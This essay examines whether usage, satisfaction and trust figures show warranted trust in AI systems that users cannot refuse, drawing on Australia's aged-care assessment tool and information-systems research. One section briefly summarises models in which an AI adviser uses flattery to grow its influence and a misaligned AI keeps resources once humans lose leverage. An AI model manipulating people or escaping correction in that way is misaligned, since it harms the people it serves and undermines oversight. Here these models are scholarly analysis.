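# Measuring warranted trust in AI when users cannot opt out

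## What trust means when there is no way to refuse

Trust in an automated system is warranted when the system has earned it by being able to do its job. Organisations rarely measure warranted trust directly. Instead, they count users, ask people how satisfied they are and whether they trust the service, and treat high numbers as a sign that the system deserves people's reliance. This reasoning is plausible where people can go elsewhere, because a bad product loses customers. But many of the people who depend on AI, and on older kinds of algorithm, are captive users, who must use a system or accept its judgement of them and have no practical alternative. They claim a benefit from the only agency that pays it, work for an employer who has made a tool compulsory, or have the one health insurer that comes with their job. It is much harder to say how well the same numbers indicate warranted trust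 among these people.

### A claimant in Australia

Older Australians who want government-subsidised care at home have to go through the Integrated Assessment Tool, a national digital system for deciding what they need and are eligible for (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). A human assessor enters the information, and algorithms then set the person's funding level and, for the Support at Home programme, their priority. The funding algorithm is "rules-based" (Australian National Audit Office, *Aged care single assessment system*), so it is not AI in today's sense, but the applicant's position would be the same if a learned model produced the answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that assessors have no authority to replace the result, even when it looks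 clinically inappropriate (reported by EconoTimes in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Applicants who dislike the outcome can ask for a review, pay privately or go without.

An agency defending such a tool can cite figures for usage, satisfaction and stated trust. The health department cited more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the funding algorithm. For satisfaction and trust, the government runs its own survey. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results* for 2025 reports that 69% of people who had used public services were satisfied with them, and that 62% of people trusted them while 12% distrusted them. These percentages cover public services as a whole, not the assessment tool, but ministers do cite them. In a joint release from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations,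 they presented the survey as proof of progress towards services that are "responsive, reliable and focused on meeting people's needs". In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust in Australia's public institutions*, the government also cited Australians' above-average confidence in the public sector's use of AI.

Apparently nobody knows how often the tool gets a person's funding wrong. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct. An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, points out that the tool combines eleven separately validated instruments whose errors compound, and that no studies show how well the combined assessments predict the services people end up needing. The department cited 22,000 live trials from 2023, but these tested the questions, on an earlier version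 of the tool. Nobody trialled the algorithm before rollout, according to Senate testimony reported by Aged Care Guide.

SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) is about Lynne, whose father received a low priority rating before he died. Neither a death after a low rating nor the completion of 200,000 assessments shows whether the ratings are right. Political pressure has still grown. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). An independent review of the tool is due in the first half of 2027.

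### Trust, trustworthiness and the contract

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. For an AI system, it is the capacity to do what the system is supposed to do for the people who depend on it. One can easily exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted their doctor and would probably have said so in a survey.

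Satisfaction also differs from trust. In the Australian survey, 28% of people who distrusted public services were still satisfied with them. Someone can distrust an agency and still be content with how it handled their passport.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of what a person trusts a system to do. On this account, all trust in AI is trust that some contract will hold. A person trusts a system when they believe it can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust requires a perceived risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

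A single system can have several contracts, and it may meet one while breaching another. The Australian department described standardisation as a way to allocate limited funds consistently and equitably, while the Ombudsman wanted staff to be able to step in when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. An algorithm that gave every applicant with the same answers the same inadequate package would meet the department's contract but not the Ombudsman's. Contracts also depend on context. A tool might be dependable for someone with ordinary mobility problems but very unreliable for someone with dementia and no family nearby. A question like "do you trust the service?" doesn't distinguish between these contracts or contexts.

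The remaining term is reliance, which philosophers mostly use for a thinner relation than trust. Durán and Pozzi give the examples of a lamp and a car, whose failure disappoints their owner but does not betray anyone. They describe trust as reliance plus some "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. Several philosophers conclude that nobody can really trust an AI system, only rely on it. Here, reliance has a broader meaning, which is acting on a system's output, or being subject to it, whether or not one trusts it. The Australian applicant relies on the algorithm from the moment it sets the funding level, even while thinking it useless.

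Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and frequent confusion between it and appropriate reliance. In an early experiment they describe (Bauhs and Cooke, 1994), giving people information about an expert system helped bring their confidence into line with its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The distinction matters because even people who are free to ignore a machine can change their opinion of it without much change in how they use it.

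### What makes trust warranted

In Jacovi and colleagues' central definition, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. By their counterfactual criterion, trust is unwarranted if a hypothetical change in the system's ability to keep the contract would not change the trust.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model with a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a well-funded project can afford both, so a user who trusts the model for its looks will often be right. But suppose someone quietly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone. This user would trust the model as much as before, so the trust was unwarranted all along, even while the model was good. A user whose trust came from watching the predictions succeed would lose some of it. The example has some basis in a study that Jacovi and colleagues cite,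 by Ghassemi and others, in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

Distrust, likewise, is warranted when the system's incapacity causes it. If an applicant distrusts the aged-care tool because they dislike computers, that distrust is unwarranted, however bad the tool is.

Asking people how much they trust a system therefore cannot show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues make this point and propose instead to change the system's quality and observe whether trust changes with it. They also describe two ways trustworthiness can cause trust. A person may understand how the system reasons and find that its reasoning matches what good reasoning on the subject should look like. Or the person may have evidence that the system performs well, from expert opinion, its record in use, or tests on cases with known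 answers.

Both routes are poor in the Australian case. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", and although the department published information about the funding algorithm in October 2026, it was not clear that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. No error rate is available to show how well the tool performs. Applicants have only their own experience of one assessment, perhaps two, and the stories of friends. This is limited evidence, and a person who receives too little care may not know what the right amount would have been. If most applicants said they trusted the tool, it would be fair to ask what had caused that trust.

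### Whether trust needs a choice

When Jacovi and colleagues discuss credit scoring, they distinguish the loan officer, who risks a default, from the applicant, who risks an undeserved refusal. They write that the applicant can also trust the model, and add in brackets, "if they have a choice as to whether to use the AI model". They do not develop this condition, but it fits their definition of trust, which requires a person to accept vulnerability. A captive user is vulnerable without having accepted it. Their definition of distrust has the same difficulty, because the distrustful person is supposed to decline the exposure, and a captive user who believes the algorithm is wrong is exposed to it anyway.

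The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), an essay from the 1980s. He reserves "trust" for situations in which a person chooses one course over another despite the chance of disappointment, such as buying a used car, his standard case, or leaving a child with a new babysitter. The person could decline and go without the car or the evening out. "Confidence" is the attitude of someone who considers no alternative, as people do when they leave the house each morning without thinking about whether to carry a weapon. When things go wrong, the buyer of a bad car regrets the decision to buy it, whereas a person whose confidence fails blames something outside themselves.

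For Luhmann, the boundary between confidence and trust can move even when the thing relied on stays the same. Confidence may turn into trust when avoiding the relation becomes possible, or when people realize that it is possible. Elections turn some political confidence into trust, which can revert to confidence if voters decide that voting makes no difference. An applicant who discovers that private care is affordable has moved from confidence to trust, though the algorithm has not changed. On this reading, a survey that asks captive users about trust measures their confidence instead.

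Piotr Cofta, who works on formal models of trust, disagrees. His *Trust, choice, and self-preservation* (2019) starts from situations in which people have no apparent choice, act as though they trust, and later describe what they did in the language of trust. In one, a hospital patient learns that only one doctor can perform the operation. Time is short, and the patient comes to trust the surgeon, possibly on nothing more than a good bedside manner. Cofta explains this by self-preservation. The patient compares the danger of trusting with the danger of not trusting and takes the smaller one, even if that means trusting someone less reliable than they would like. Cofta considers this trust real and even rational, although the patient decided under pressure.

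Cofta presents the opposing view fairly. Lewicki and Bunker held in 1995 that trust always requires a choice, and Cofta's own 2007 work suggested that people with no choice may not trust at all and merely hide this behind "trust-like behaviour". The political scientist Russell Hardin took a position in between. He thought citizens have something closer to confidence or "quasi-trust" in a government they cannot replace with another. Cofta's model is theoretical. It accounts for a set of illustrative cases, but no experiment in the paper tests it against the rival view, so the dispute remains open.

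Some of the disagreement about whether people can trust what they cannot refuse seems to be verbal, and measurement can go ahead without settling it. If Cofta is right, the surgeon's patient does trust the surgeon, but because of need and bedside manner, and would have trusted a clumsier surgeon with the same manner just as much. Jacovi and colleagues would call this trust real but unwarranted. If Lewicki and Bunker are right, the patient signed the consent form without trusting the surgeon, and would have signed it for a clumsier one too. On either theory, the signature is no evidence of the surgeon's skill, though the patient's account of the recovery might be good evidence. An attitude or behaviour is useful evidence only if it would have been different had the surgeon, or the AI system, been worse.

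A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if the system is trustworthy than if it is not. Suppose a tool that nearly always sets the right funding level would score above 65% for satisfaction in nine surveys out of ten, and a tool that is wrong a third of the time would do so in six out of ten. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. If an observer initially thought the two tools equally likely, a high score should raise their probability for the good one from 50% to 60%. If the bad tool would also score that high nine times in ten, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from the score. The calculation does not depend on whether the respondents' attitude counts as trust.

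Cofta's discussion of monopolies gives a reason for caution about what such figures may measure. Cofta says people can come to terms with a monopolist by accepting it as it is and being content with regular behaviour, even when that behaviour does not always benefit them. People with that attitude could be content with a system that made the same mistake every time.

### Three kinds of captivity

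What people can report about a system they cannot refuse depends on their situation. One large group is people subject to a system's decisions, such as benefit claimants, patients whose insurer uses an algorithm to approve treatment, and the older Australians above. They may never see the system. They bear the loss when it errs, but each of them usually knows only about their own case. Their exit cost (what a person loses by refusing or leaving) is the benefit or treatment itself.

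Staff who are ordered to use a tool are in nearly the opposite position. An aged-care assessor sees many applicants and can compare the algorithm's answer with professional judgement each time, so assessors as a group are well placed to notice a pattern of errors. The consequences fall mainly on someone else. Refusing would put their jobs at risk and, in this case, would have no legal effect, since Aged Care Guide reports that assessors cannot depart from the algorithm even when they disagree with it. Some told Aged Care Insite that the tool "handcuffs" their judgement, according to a summary headed *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), but the record of their decisions will still show complete agreement with the algorithm.

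Under entrenched reliance, use is formally voluntary but has become too hard to give up. Cofta's example is a group of students who know that their favourite social media site manipulates content and compromises their privacy. They stay, and trust that it will improve, because leaving would cut them off from social life as they know it. The difficulty of leaving depends on how many of their friends remain, so it can increase without anyone intending it, and it varies from person to person. A few people will always find it easy enough to leave, which makes this the least complete of the three kinds of captivity. It is also the easiest to miss, because the usage figures look like those of a popular product.

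These categories overlap. A caseworker whose agency requires an AI system may also lose the habit of working without it after some years.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation's service gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Managers can easily count exits but can't learn from them what went wrong. They can learn it from complaints, but complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it. Captive users have only voice, and their complaints carry less weight because they can't threaten to leave. But a monopoly also keeps its most demanding customers, who would complain the loudest and who tend to leave first when they can. Hirschman thought this was one reason a bad public service can end up worse with a little competition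 than with none. It is therefore hard to predict whether captive users will complain more or less than users who can leave. In Australia they seem to have been both quiet and noisy within a few weeks. In March 2026 the responsible minister was insisting that complaints about the assessment tool were minimal, and in April the Ombudsman opened an investigation after what Aged Care Insite called a surge in them.

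## The view that compulsion empties the signal

Researchers who study office computer systems ran into the problem of captive users decades before anyone had to use AI. In *Information Systems Success*, DeLone and McLean (1992) drew on 180 articles to ask how to tell whether an organisation's information system has succeeded. They sorted the measures into six groups, and use was one of the most common. Some researchers had logged queries or connection time, while others had asked managers how much they used the system. DeLone and McLean thought the amount of use made sense as a measure of success only when people used a system by choice, and not when they were "captive users".

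Seddon and Kiew, in *A Partial Test and Development of DeLone and McLean's Model*, quote another wording of the same restriction: "usage, either perceived or actual, is only pertinent when such use is voluntary". Researchers count use because they assume that a system in use must be useful. But if an employer requires it, hours of use may be much the same for a useful system and a useless one. Their example was an accounting system that university staff had to use. Written comments from the staff showed that their hours depended on their department's needs, not on what they wanted. Their opinions of the system turned out to be more informative than their hours.

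The view that compulsion empties the signal applies this restriction to AI and extends it to people who could leave but would lose a lot by doing so. The view is strongest for usage figures, because people who have to use a system are counted as users whether or not they trust it.

### Use without a choice

Suppose 80% of people would choose to use a trustworthy system and 40% would choose to use an untrustworthy one. The likelihood ratio for one person's use is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. An observer who initially gives the system a 50% chance of being trustworthy should raise that to 67% after seeing one person choose it. If the person refuses it instead, the observer should lower the estimate from 50% to 25%, because 20% of people would refuse a trustworthy system and 60% would refuse an untrustworthy one.

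Now suppose an employer or agency makes the system compulsory. Everyone uses it whether or not it is trustworthy, so the ratio is 1 and the observer's estimate stays at 50%. Nobody can refuse, so the observer can't learn from refusals either.

Adding more compulsory users does not strengthen the evidence. If ten people each chose the voluntary system independently, their ratios would multiply to 1,024, which is overwhelming evidence. A million compulsory users have a combined ratio of 1, because each one's ratio is 1. Australia's 200,000 aged-care assessments were also compulsory, so they are evidence only that the tool can process many applications.

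One objection to this view is that compulsion rarely fixes everything about how people use a system. In *Non-Discretionary Use of Information System and the Technology Acceptance Model*, Ahmad and Basden review research on compulsory systems at work and agree that required use is always 100% and so cannot indicate quality. But they also describe work on business software by Amoako-Gyampah and Salam (2004), who separated the use a job requires from any use beyond it. Their review also covers a study by Rawstorne and colleagues (2000) of nurses who had to use a computerised patient-care system. The researchers measured whether the nurses updated care plans as changes occurred, and the nurses tended to save their updates for the end of the day or week. They also measured whether the nurses used the plans to organise care and to teach students and new graduates. A log that recorded only whether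 each nurse used the system would have missed these behaviours.

A defender of the view can accept the point, because the view applies only to use that people cannot refuse. If 60% of staff would go beyond the required minimum with a good tool and 30% with a bad one, going beyond it has a ratio of 2, just as voluntary use did. DeLone and McLean mention an early attempt to measure this kind of use, in which Maish (1979) judged systems by people's voluntary use of computer terminals and voluntary requests for additional reports.

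In practice the extra use is often hard to interpret. It has to be actually optional. Under a quota of 200 queries, an observer learns nothing from the 150th query, and learns something from the 201st only if managers aren't also ranking staff by their totals. Even optional use can be ambiguous, since people may spend longer in a system because it helps them or because they keep having to correct it. The nurses may have delayed their updates because the system was clumsy or because the ward was busy. Ahmad and Basden instead attribute the delay to how people form intentions, which takes time and knowledge of a new system.

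The objection also applies mainly to staff. An older person applying for home care can't choose how much to use the algorithm, because their only "use" of it is receiving the funding level it produces.

### When leaving has a price

Most situations lie between free choice and complete compulsion. In a simple model of these situations, each person estimates how much a system is worth to them compared with the best alternative. These estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 if the system is trustworthy or −1 if it is untrustworthy.

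If leaving has no cost, people leave when the value they perceive falls below zero. If leaving has an exit cost of *c*, measured in the same units, they leave only when that value falls below −*c*. The share who stay is then Φ(*c* + 1) for the trustworthy system and Φ(*c* − 1) for the untrustworthy one, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. In the table, the ratio for staying is the probability of staying with the trustworthy system divided by the probability of staying with the untrustworthy one. The ratio for leaving divides the untrustworthy system's probability by the trustworthy one's, so it measures evidence against the system.

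| Exit cost *c* | Stay if trustworthy | Stay if untrustworthy | Ratio for staying (in favour) | Ratio for leaving (against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 1.95 | about 22 |
| 3 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 1.02 | about 720 |

When leaving is free, one person's decision to stay should move an observer from 50% to 84%. An exit cost of 1 lowers the second figure to 66%, and a cost of 3 lowers it to less than 51%. So a high enough exit cost makes continued use nearly worthless as evidence, even when people are allowed to leave.

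As the cost of leaving rises, leaving becomes stronger evidence about the system even as staying becomes weaker evidence. At a cost of 3, only users with a very low opinion of the system leave. About 2,275 in every 100,000 do so if the system is untrustworthy, compared with about three if it is trustworthy. An organisation that reports 98% retention and overlooks the 2% who left may therefore be reporting the less informative figure.

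The ratio of about 720 for leaving at a cost of 3 holds only if nobody leaves for unrelated reasons, such as changing jobs, moving abroad or recovering from the illness they were claiming for. If 1% of users leave each kind of system for such reasons, the ratio falls to about 3, so a rare exit is strong evidence only if someone finds out why the person left.

### Why an exit rate is hard to read

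In the model, any trustworthy system loses the same share of its users as an untrustworthy system whose exit cost is 2 higher. For example, about 2.3% of people leave a trustworthy system when the exit cost is 1, and exactly the same share leave an untrustworthy system when the exit cost is 3. The extra exit cost cancels the difference of 2 between the average opinions of the two systems.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger sample would let the observer measure the 2.3% more precisely, but it wouldn't help them tell which of the two systems they were looking at. For that they need separate information about the cost of leaving, which could make exit rates very useful. Suppose an observer knows that the cost is 3 and that none of 100 independent users has left. An untrustworthy system would keep all 100 only about one time in ten, while a trustworthy one would nearly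 always keep them. The combined ratio for all 100 staying would then be about 10, although the ratio for each user is only 1.02.

Observers usually don't know a service's switching costs, and cannot safely infer them from a similar service. Chen and Hitt's 2002 study of online brokers, which *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites in a discussion of AI services, found that switching costs varied substantially between firms in the same industry. The same discussion cites Engels (2016) on one cause of these costs. If people can't take their data with them, what they have already invested in a platform makes it harder to leave, and they have less power to negotiate when its prices or services change.

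It would be worse still if untrustworthy systems tended to be the ones that are hard to leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. In its model, a vendor sells an AI system to an organisation that builds its work around it. The vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and the buyer decides how closely to monitor the system. A buyer that cannot easily switch can do less about the faults it finds, so it gains less from monitoring and does less of it. The vendor is then less likely to be caught, and spends less on prevention.

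In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% without any prevention, 37% with a switching cost of 9, and 27% when that cost falls to 1. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not from data on real contracts. The mechanism is still plausible, and it can reverse what staying and leaving indicate in the exit-cost model. Suppose trustworthy systems typically have an exit cost of 1 and untrustworthy ones a cost of 4. Then 97.7% of people stay with a trustworthy system and 99.9% stay with an untrustworthy one. Staying is now very slight evidence against the system, and leaving is about 17 times more probable if the system is trustworthy. An observer who didn't know the costs differed would draw the wrong conclusion from both.

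### What people are able to perceive

These calculations all assume that people's perceptions reflect the system's quality. The model sets the average opinion at +1 for a trustworthy system and −1 for an untrustworthy one. If people couldn't tell the two apart, both averages would be the same, and staying and leaving would each have a ratio of 1 even if nothing discouraged people from leaving.

It also matters if users only partly misjudge a system. Suppose a pleasant interface raises their average opinion of the untrustworthy system from −1 to +0.5. When leaving is free, the ratio for staying falls from 5.3 to 1.2. At an exit cost of 3, the ratio for leaving falls from about 720 to about 7. So the free market assumed in the argument, where bad products lose their customers, may also be less informative than it looks.

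*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes one way a person's reliance on an AI adviser could grow without the advice getting any better. In its model, the person at each step either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Flattering or engaging messages make the person more likely to follow the advice next time, and the effect fades when such messages stop. The adviser can therefore use its present influence to gain more influence later. The model is deliberately crude and leaves out people who learn from the advice and then make a different plan of their own, as many sensible people do.

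The assumption about perception also limits what the exit-cost model can show. The model shows that people's behaviour becomes uninformative when the exit cost is high, but it doesn't show the same for their opinions. Someone who stays only because the exit cost is 3 may think the system is dreadful and be willing to say so in a survey. To extend the view from usage to satisfaction scores and stated trust, a defender needs evidence that compulsion also changes what people notice or what they are prepared to say.

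### Lost feedback across a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument about whole societies. It starts from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. Consumers can stop buying, workers can strike, and a state depends on its citizens' participation. As AI replaces human labour and decision-making, institutions lose less when people withdraw, and people find it harder to opt out. Voting and consumer choice also become less effective. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence this way without any sudden takeover by AI.

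A customer who leaves a company gives it information and also costs it money. The likelihood-ratio argument is about the information, but Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with the cost, since an institution could know that people were unhappy and still have no reason to respond.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much humans could gain by threatening to withdraw their cooperation from an AI. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, and in the simplest case the AI's goals give no weight to human welfare. With all the resources but no human help, the AI can produce a fraction θ of what it could produce with that help. It therefore benefits from keeping humans' cooperation only if their share is less than 1 − θ. Cooperation can earn humans up to 70% of the resources if θ is 0.3, but no more than 5% if θ is 0.95.

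Suppose humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this is also enough to sustain the work they contribute. Once θ reaches 0.8, exchange alone can no longer keep them that well off, though they could still stay at that level if they were able to impose heavy losses on the AI. Mohseni assumes that θ rises as AI becomes more capable. This cannot be derived from the model, and new kinds of work for humans might keep θ low.

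Without this leverage, Mohseni argues, people's welfare depends on the AI being aligned with them. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Mohseni lists customers leaving as one possible sanction, along with monitoring and developers retiring a system. If leaving were very difficult, that sanction would be weaker, and alignment would depend more on the other two.

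Something similar can happen inside a single organisation. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, managers may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. In the exit-cost model, *c* has risen although the rules are the same. The organisation can avoid this increase by keeping a fallback system running, retaining staff who know how to do the work, and testing the changeover procedure.

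Critics of Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the wider decline will happen. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many owners and lasting checks and balances. It sees little reason to think that AI systems in China and America, for example, would collude. If that is right, competition between suppliers could keep it easy for many consumers to leave a supplier. But users can be captive even without collusion, because a benefit claimant has to deal with one agency however many companies sell AI to it.

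*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection. Even if people no longer earn wages, some will own capital, and their spending will continue to influence what AI systems produce. This would preserve feedback from consumers, but mostly from rich ones, since by the essay's own account only a small fraction of people are likely to own the capital and economic power is likely to become much more concentrated. The essay also suggests that society can respond to gradual problems as they emerge. That is a fair reason not to treat the outcome as settled, but it relies on people noticing the problems, and usage and retention figures won't reveal them if they stay high while services get worse.

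In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that strengthens the trend, and describe a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America has more recently fought for rules on AI. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Political protest is a better counterexample, because it can work even for people whose labour nobody needs.

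People have already protested, on a small scale, because they felt unable to leave an AI system. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the backlash from ChatGPT users when OpenAI decided to retire the GPT-4o model. ChatGPT was central to their work or study, and some thought of the model as a companion who could not exist on another company's service. Because they had no acceptable way to leave, they used collective pressure, giving feedback through voice instead of exit. It is less clear what the protest shows about the model's quality, since these users were attached to the model they were defending, and people can become strongly attached to a model that isn't trustworthy.

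## The view that captive users' reports are still evidence

People can dislike a system that their employer requires them to use. *Impact of User Satisfaction with Mandated CRM Use on Employee Service Quality* (Hsieh, Rai and colleagues, 2012) gives this as a reason to study satisfaction among call-centre staff whose software is compulsory. Their hours of use reflect what managers expect, but they still form their own opinions of the software. On this view, an organisation with captive users should ignore its usage figures and pay attention to what people say about the system.

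Since the 1990s, many researchers who study office systems have measured perceived usefulness and satisfaction instead of use. Perceived usefulness is how much people believe a system helps them do their job, and satisfaction is how they feel about it overall. Seddon and Kiew explain the difference with cars. A new $30,000 car may be only slightly more useful than the reliable $6,000 car it replaces, yet please its owner much more because of its comfort and status.

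### Surveys of compulsory systems

Seddon and Kiew surveyed 104 users of their university's compulsory accounting system, typically fairly senior clerical staff, who rated it on seven-point scales. Users' views of its ease of use, usefulness and quality of information together accounted for about 75% of the differences in their satisfaction. The share of the working week they spent on it had little relation to their satisfaction. The correlation was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and in a sample of that size it could be due to chance.

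The survey also asked people how much they would use the system if it were optional. Their answers covered the whole scale from 1 to 7, although they all had to use it. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.70 with this imagined use, but only at 0.30 with actual use. A question like this may recover some of the information lost when an employer makes use mandatory, as long as people can imagine having the choice.

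Iivari (2005), in *An empirical test of the DeLone-McLean model of information system success*, studied another compulsory system in the field. Satisfaction strongly predicted the system's "individual impact", meaning its effect on how well people do their jobs, but the amount of use did not. Gelderman, in *The relation between user satisfaction, usage of information systems and performance*, found a correlation of 0.42 between Dutch managers' satisfaction and performance, but no significant relationship between use and performance. Staples and Seddon (2004), in *Testing the technology-to-performance chain model*, compared a voluntary setting with a compulsory one. In both, people performed better when the technology suited their tasks, so that relationship doesn't seem to depend on use being voluntary.

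Compulsion may also break the link between what people think of a system and whether they intend to use it. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) studied a compulsory system in banking. Staff attitudes to using it were unrelated to their intentions to use it, according to a summary in *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology* (Chan, Thong and colleagues, 2010). Rewards and punishments may explain such intentions better. People who dislike a compulsory system may still intend to use it, so an observer who wants to know their opinion has to ask them.

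Chan and colleagues surveyed citizens instead of employees. Hong Kong required everyone to exchange their old identity card for a smart card, which also worked at automated immigration gates and for online services such as renewing a driving licence. People who booked their exchange online answered a questionnaire before collecting the card and another four months after. Among the 1,179 who completed both, beliefs held before using the card accounted for 30% of the differences in later satisfaction. The belief that the card would be useful mattered most, while what other people thought of it made no significant difference.

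This 30% is in some ways better evidence than the university's 75%, because the four-month gap meant respondents could not simply have carried the mood of one sitting from question to question. But the result also raises a doubt about satisfaction scores. People may have correctly foreseen how well the card would suit them, or they may have kept their original attitude whatever the card was like. The best predictor of expected usefulness was trust in the card. People reported that trust before they had a card, so it didn't come from their own experience of using one.

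*An examination of citizen satisfaction with mandatory e-government services* (Alkraiji, 2020) surveyed 780 foundation-year students about the online service that school leavers in Saudi Arabia must use for university admission. Ease of use and usefulness explained 21% of the differences in satisfaction, while a model that used system quality, information quality and usefulness explained 28%. Usefulness had the strongest effect in both models, and information quality had no demonstrable effect. In the university accounting study, by contrast, information quality had the strongest effect. Satisfaction scores can therefore reflect different things for different systems. An agency would need to find out what its score reflects before treating it as evidence that its information is accurate.

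### A sample that nobody has left

A survey of captive users has one advantage over a survey of voluntary users because it still reaches the unhappy people who would otherwise have left. Suppose a system serves 600 of its 1,000 users well and 400 badly, and that users are satisfied exactly when it serves them well. If 300 of the badly served users leave, a survey of those who remain will find that 600 out of 700, or 86%, are satisfied, because it misses most of the badly served users. If nobody can leave, the survey will find that 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, are satisfied, which is the true share.

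Captivity also makes it easier to tell a good system from a bad one. A better system might serve only 100 of its 1,000 users badly. If no one can leave, it scores 90%, which is 30 percentage points above the bad system. If three-quarters of the badly served users leave each system, the better one scores 97% and the worse one 86%, so the gap shrinks to less than 12 points. A company whose customers can leave could correct for this by surveying those who left, but it would first have to find them.

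This is a good argument against dismissing captive users' opinions altogether. It also reverses the usual assumption about which surveys to believe, since a system that scores 86% among people who chose to stay may have failed more of its users than one that scores 70% among people who had to stay. But the argument depends on the survey reaching all users or a random sample of them, and captive users can usually decline to answer.

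Of the 4,847 people who answered the first Hong Kong questionnaire, only 24% answered the second. Their average age was about 28, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that young people who were comfortable online were more likely to take part. In the example of 1,000 captive users, suppose 40% of the well-served users reply but only 20% of the badly served ones. Measured satisfaction will be 75%. If the rates are reversed, it will be 43%. The true figure is 60% in both cases, and the number of replies doesn't show which way the error goes.

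The choice of whom to survey can also exclude the people a system has failed. Alkraiji's respondents were all at university already, so the sample left out school leavers who never got a place, including any whom the admissions service wrongly turned away. They had been just as captive. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it surveyed only the people it was paying. Even a compulsory workplace system loses some users. Seddon and Kiew got back 134 of the 159 questionnaires they posted, but some were unusable because the person had resigned. The results don't show whether the software had anything to do with the resignations.

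Another argument for listening to captive users comes from Hirschman's account of exit and voice. In an essay on Hirschman, the financial journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) notes that complaining isn't worth the trouble when leaving is easy, as with a brand of detergent. Someone who can't switch brands has more to gain from getting the product improved.

Call-centre staff at a leading Australian telecommunications company used voice in this way after a troubled introduction of Siebel's customer-management software. Hsieh and colleagues describe a Facebook group, "I Hate Siebel", with more than 3,000 members. Employees complained that the software didn't support their work, and customer dissatisfaction with the call centre rose sharply around the same time. The group also attracted customers and people from other organisations, so managers could learn little from its size about what proportion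 of their staff were unhappy. The complaints were much better evidence of which problems to investigate, and the customers' reaction gave managers a separate reason to take the staff seriously.

### Opinions checked against other opinions

The high figures in these surveys are easy to misread. Seddon and Kiew explain 75% of the differences in satisfaction by predicting people's overall opinion of a system from the same people's opinions of its parts. Someone who dislikes the system, or gives low marks to everything, will tend to score both the system and its parts low. The 75% could have been just as high if the accounts had been full of unnoticed errors.

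Some findings about performance also rest on users' reports. Gelderman's results came from a questionnaire, and Iivari treats perceived usefulness as a measure of individual impact. The method is still common. For *Evaluating Citizen Satisfaction with Saudi Arabia's E-Government Services*, Alannsary (2025) sent a questionnaire to 500 citizens and based the evaluation on 276 valid responses.

Answers to one questionnaire tend to agree with each other, and researchers can partly correct for this. Chan and colleagues found that the weakest positive correlation between any two topics people had answered questions about at the same time was 0.27. They treated this as the amount of agreement that the method alone could produce. All but one of their significant results remained significant after they removed it. The correction accounts for people's habits in answering questions, but it can't supply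 facts that the respondents didn't know, such as whether a payment was correct.

In the accounting study, the importance people attached to the task affected perceived usefulness more than ease of use or information quality did. Seddon and Kiew conclude that people find a system more useful when its task is more important, regardless of how good the system is. This is another weakness of perceived usefulness, and it matters a great deal for public services. Few tasks are more important to a claimant than getting the rent money, so a benefits system could score well on usefulness while working badly. Satisfaction was a better measure in this respect, because the importance of the task had no significant effect on it once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

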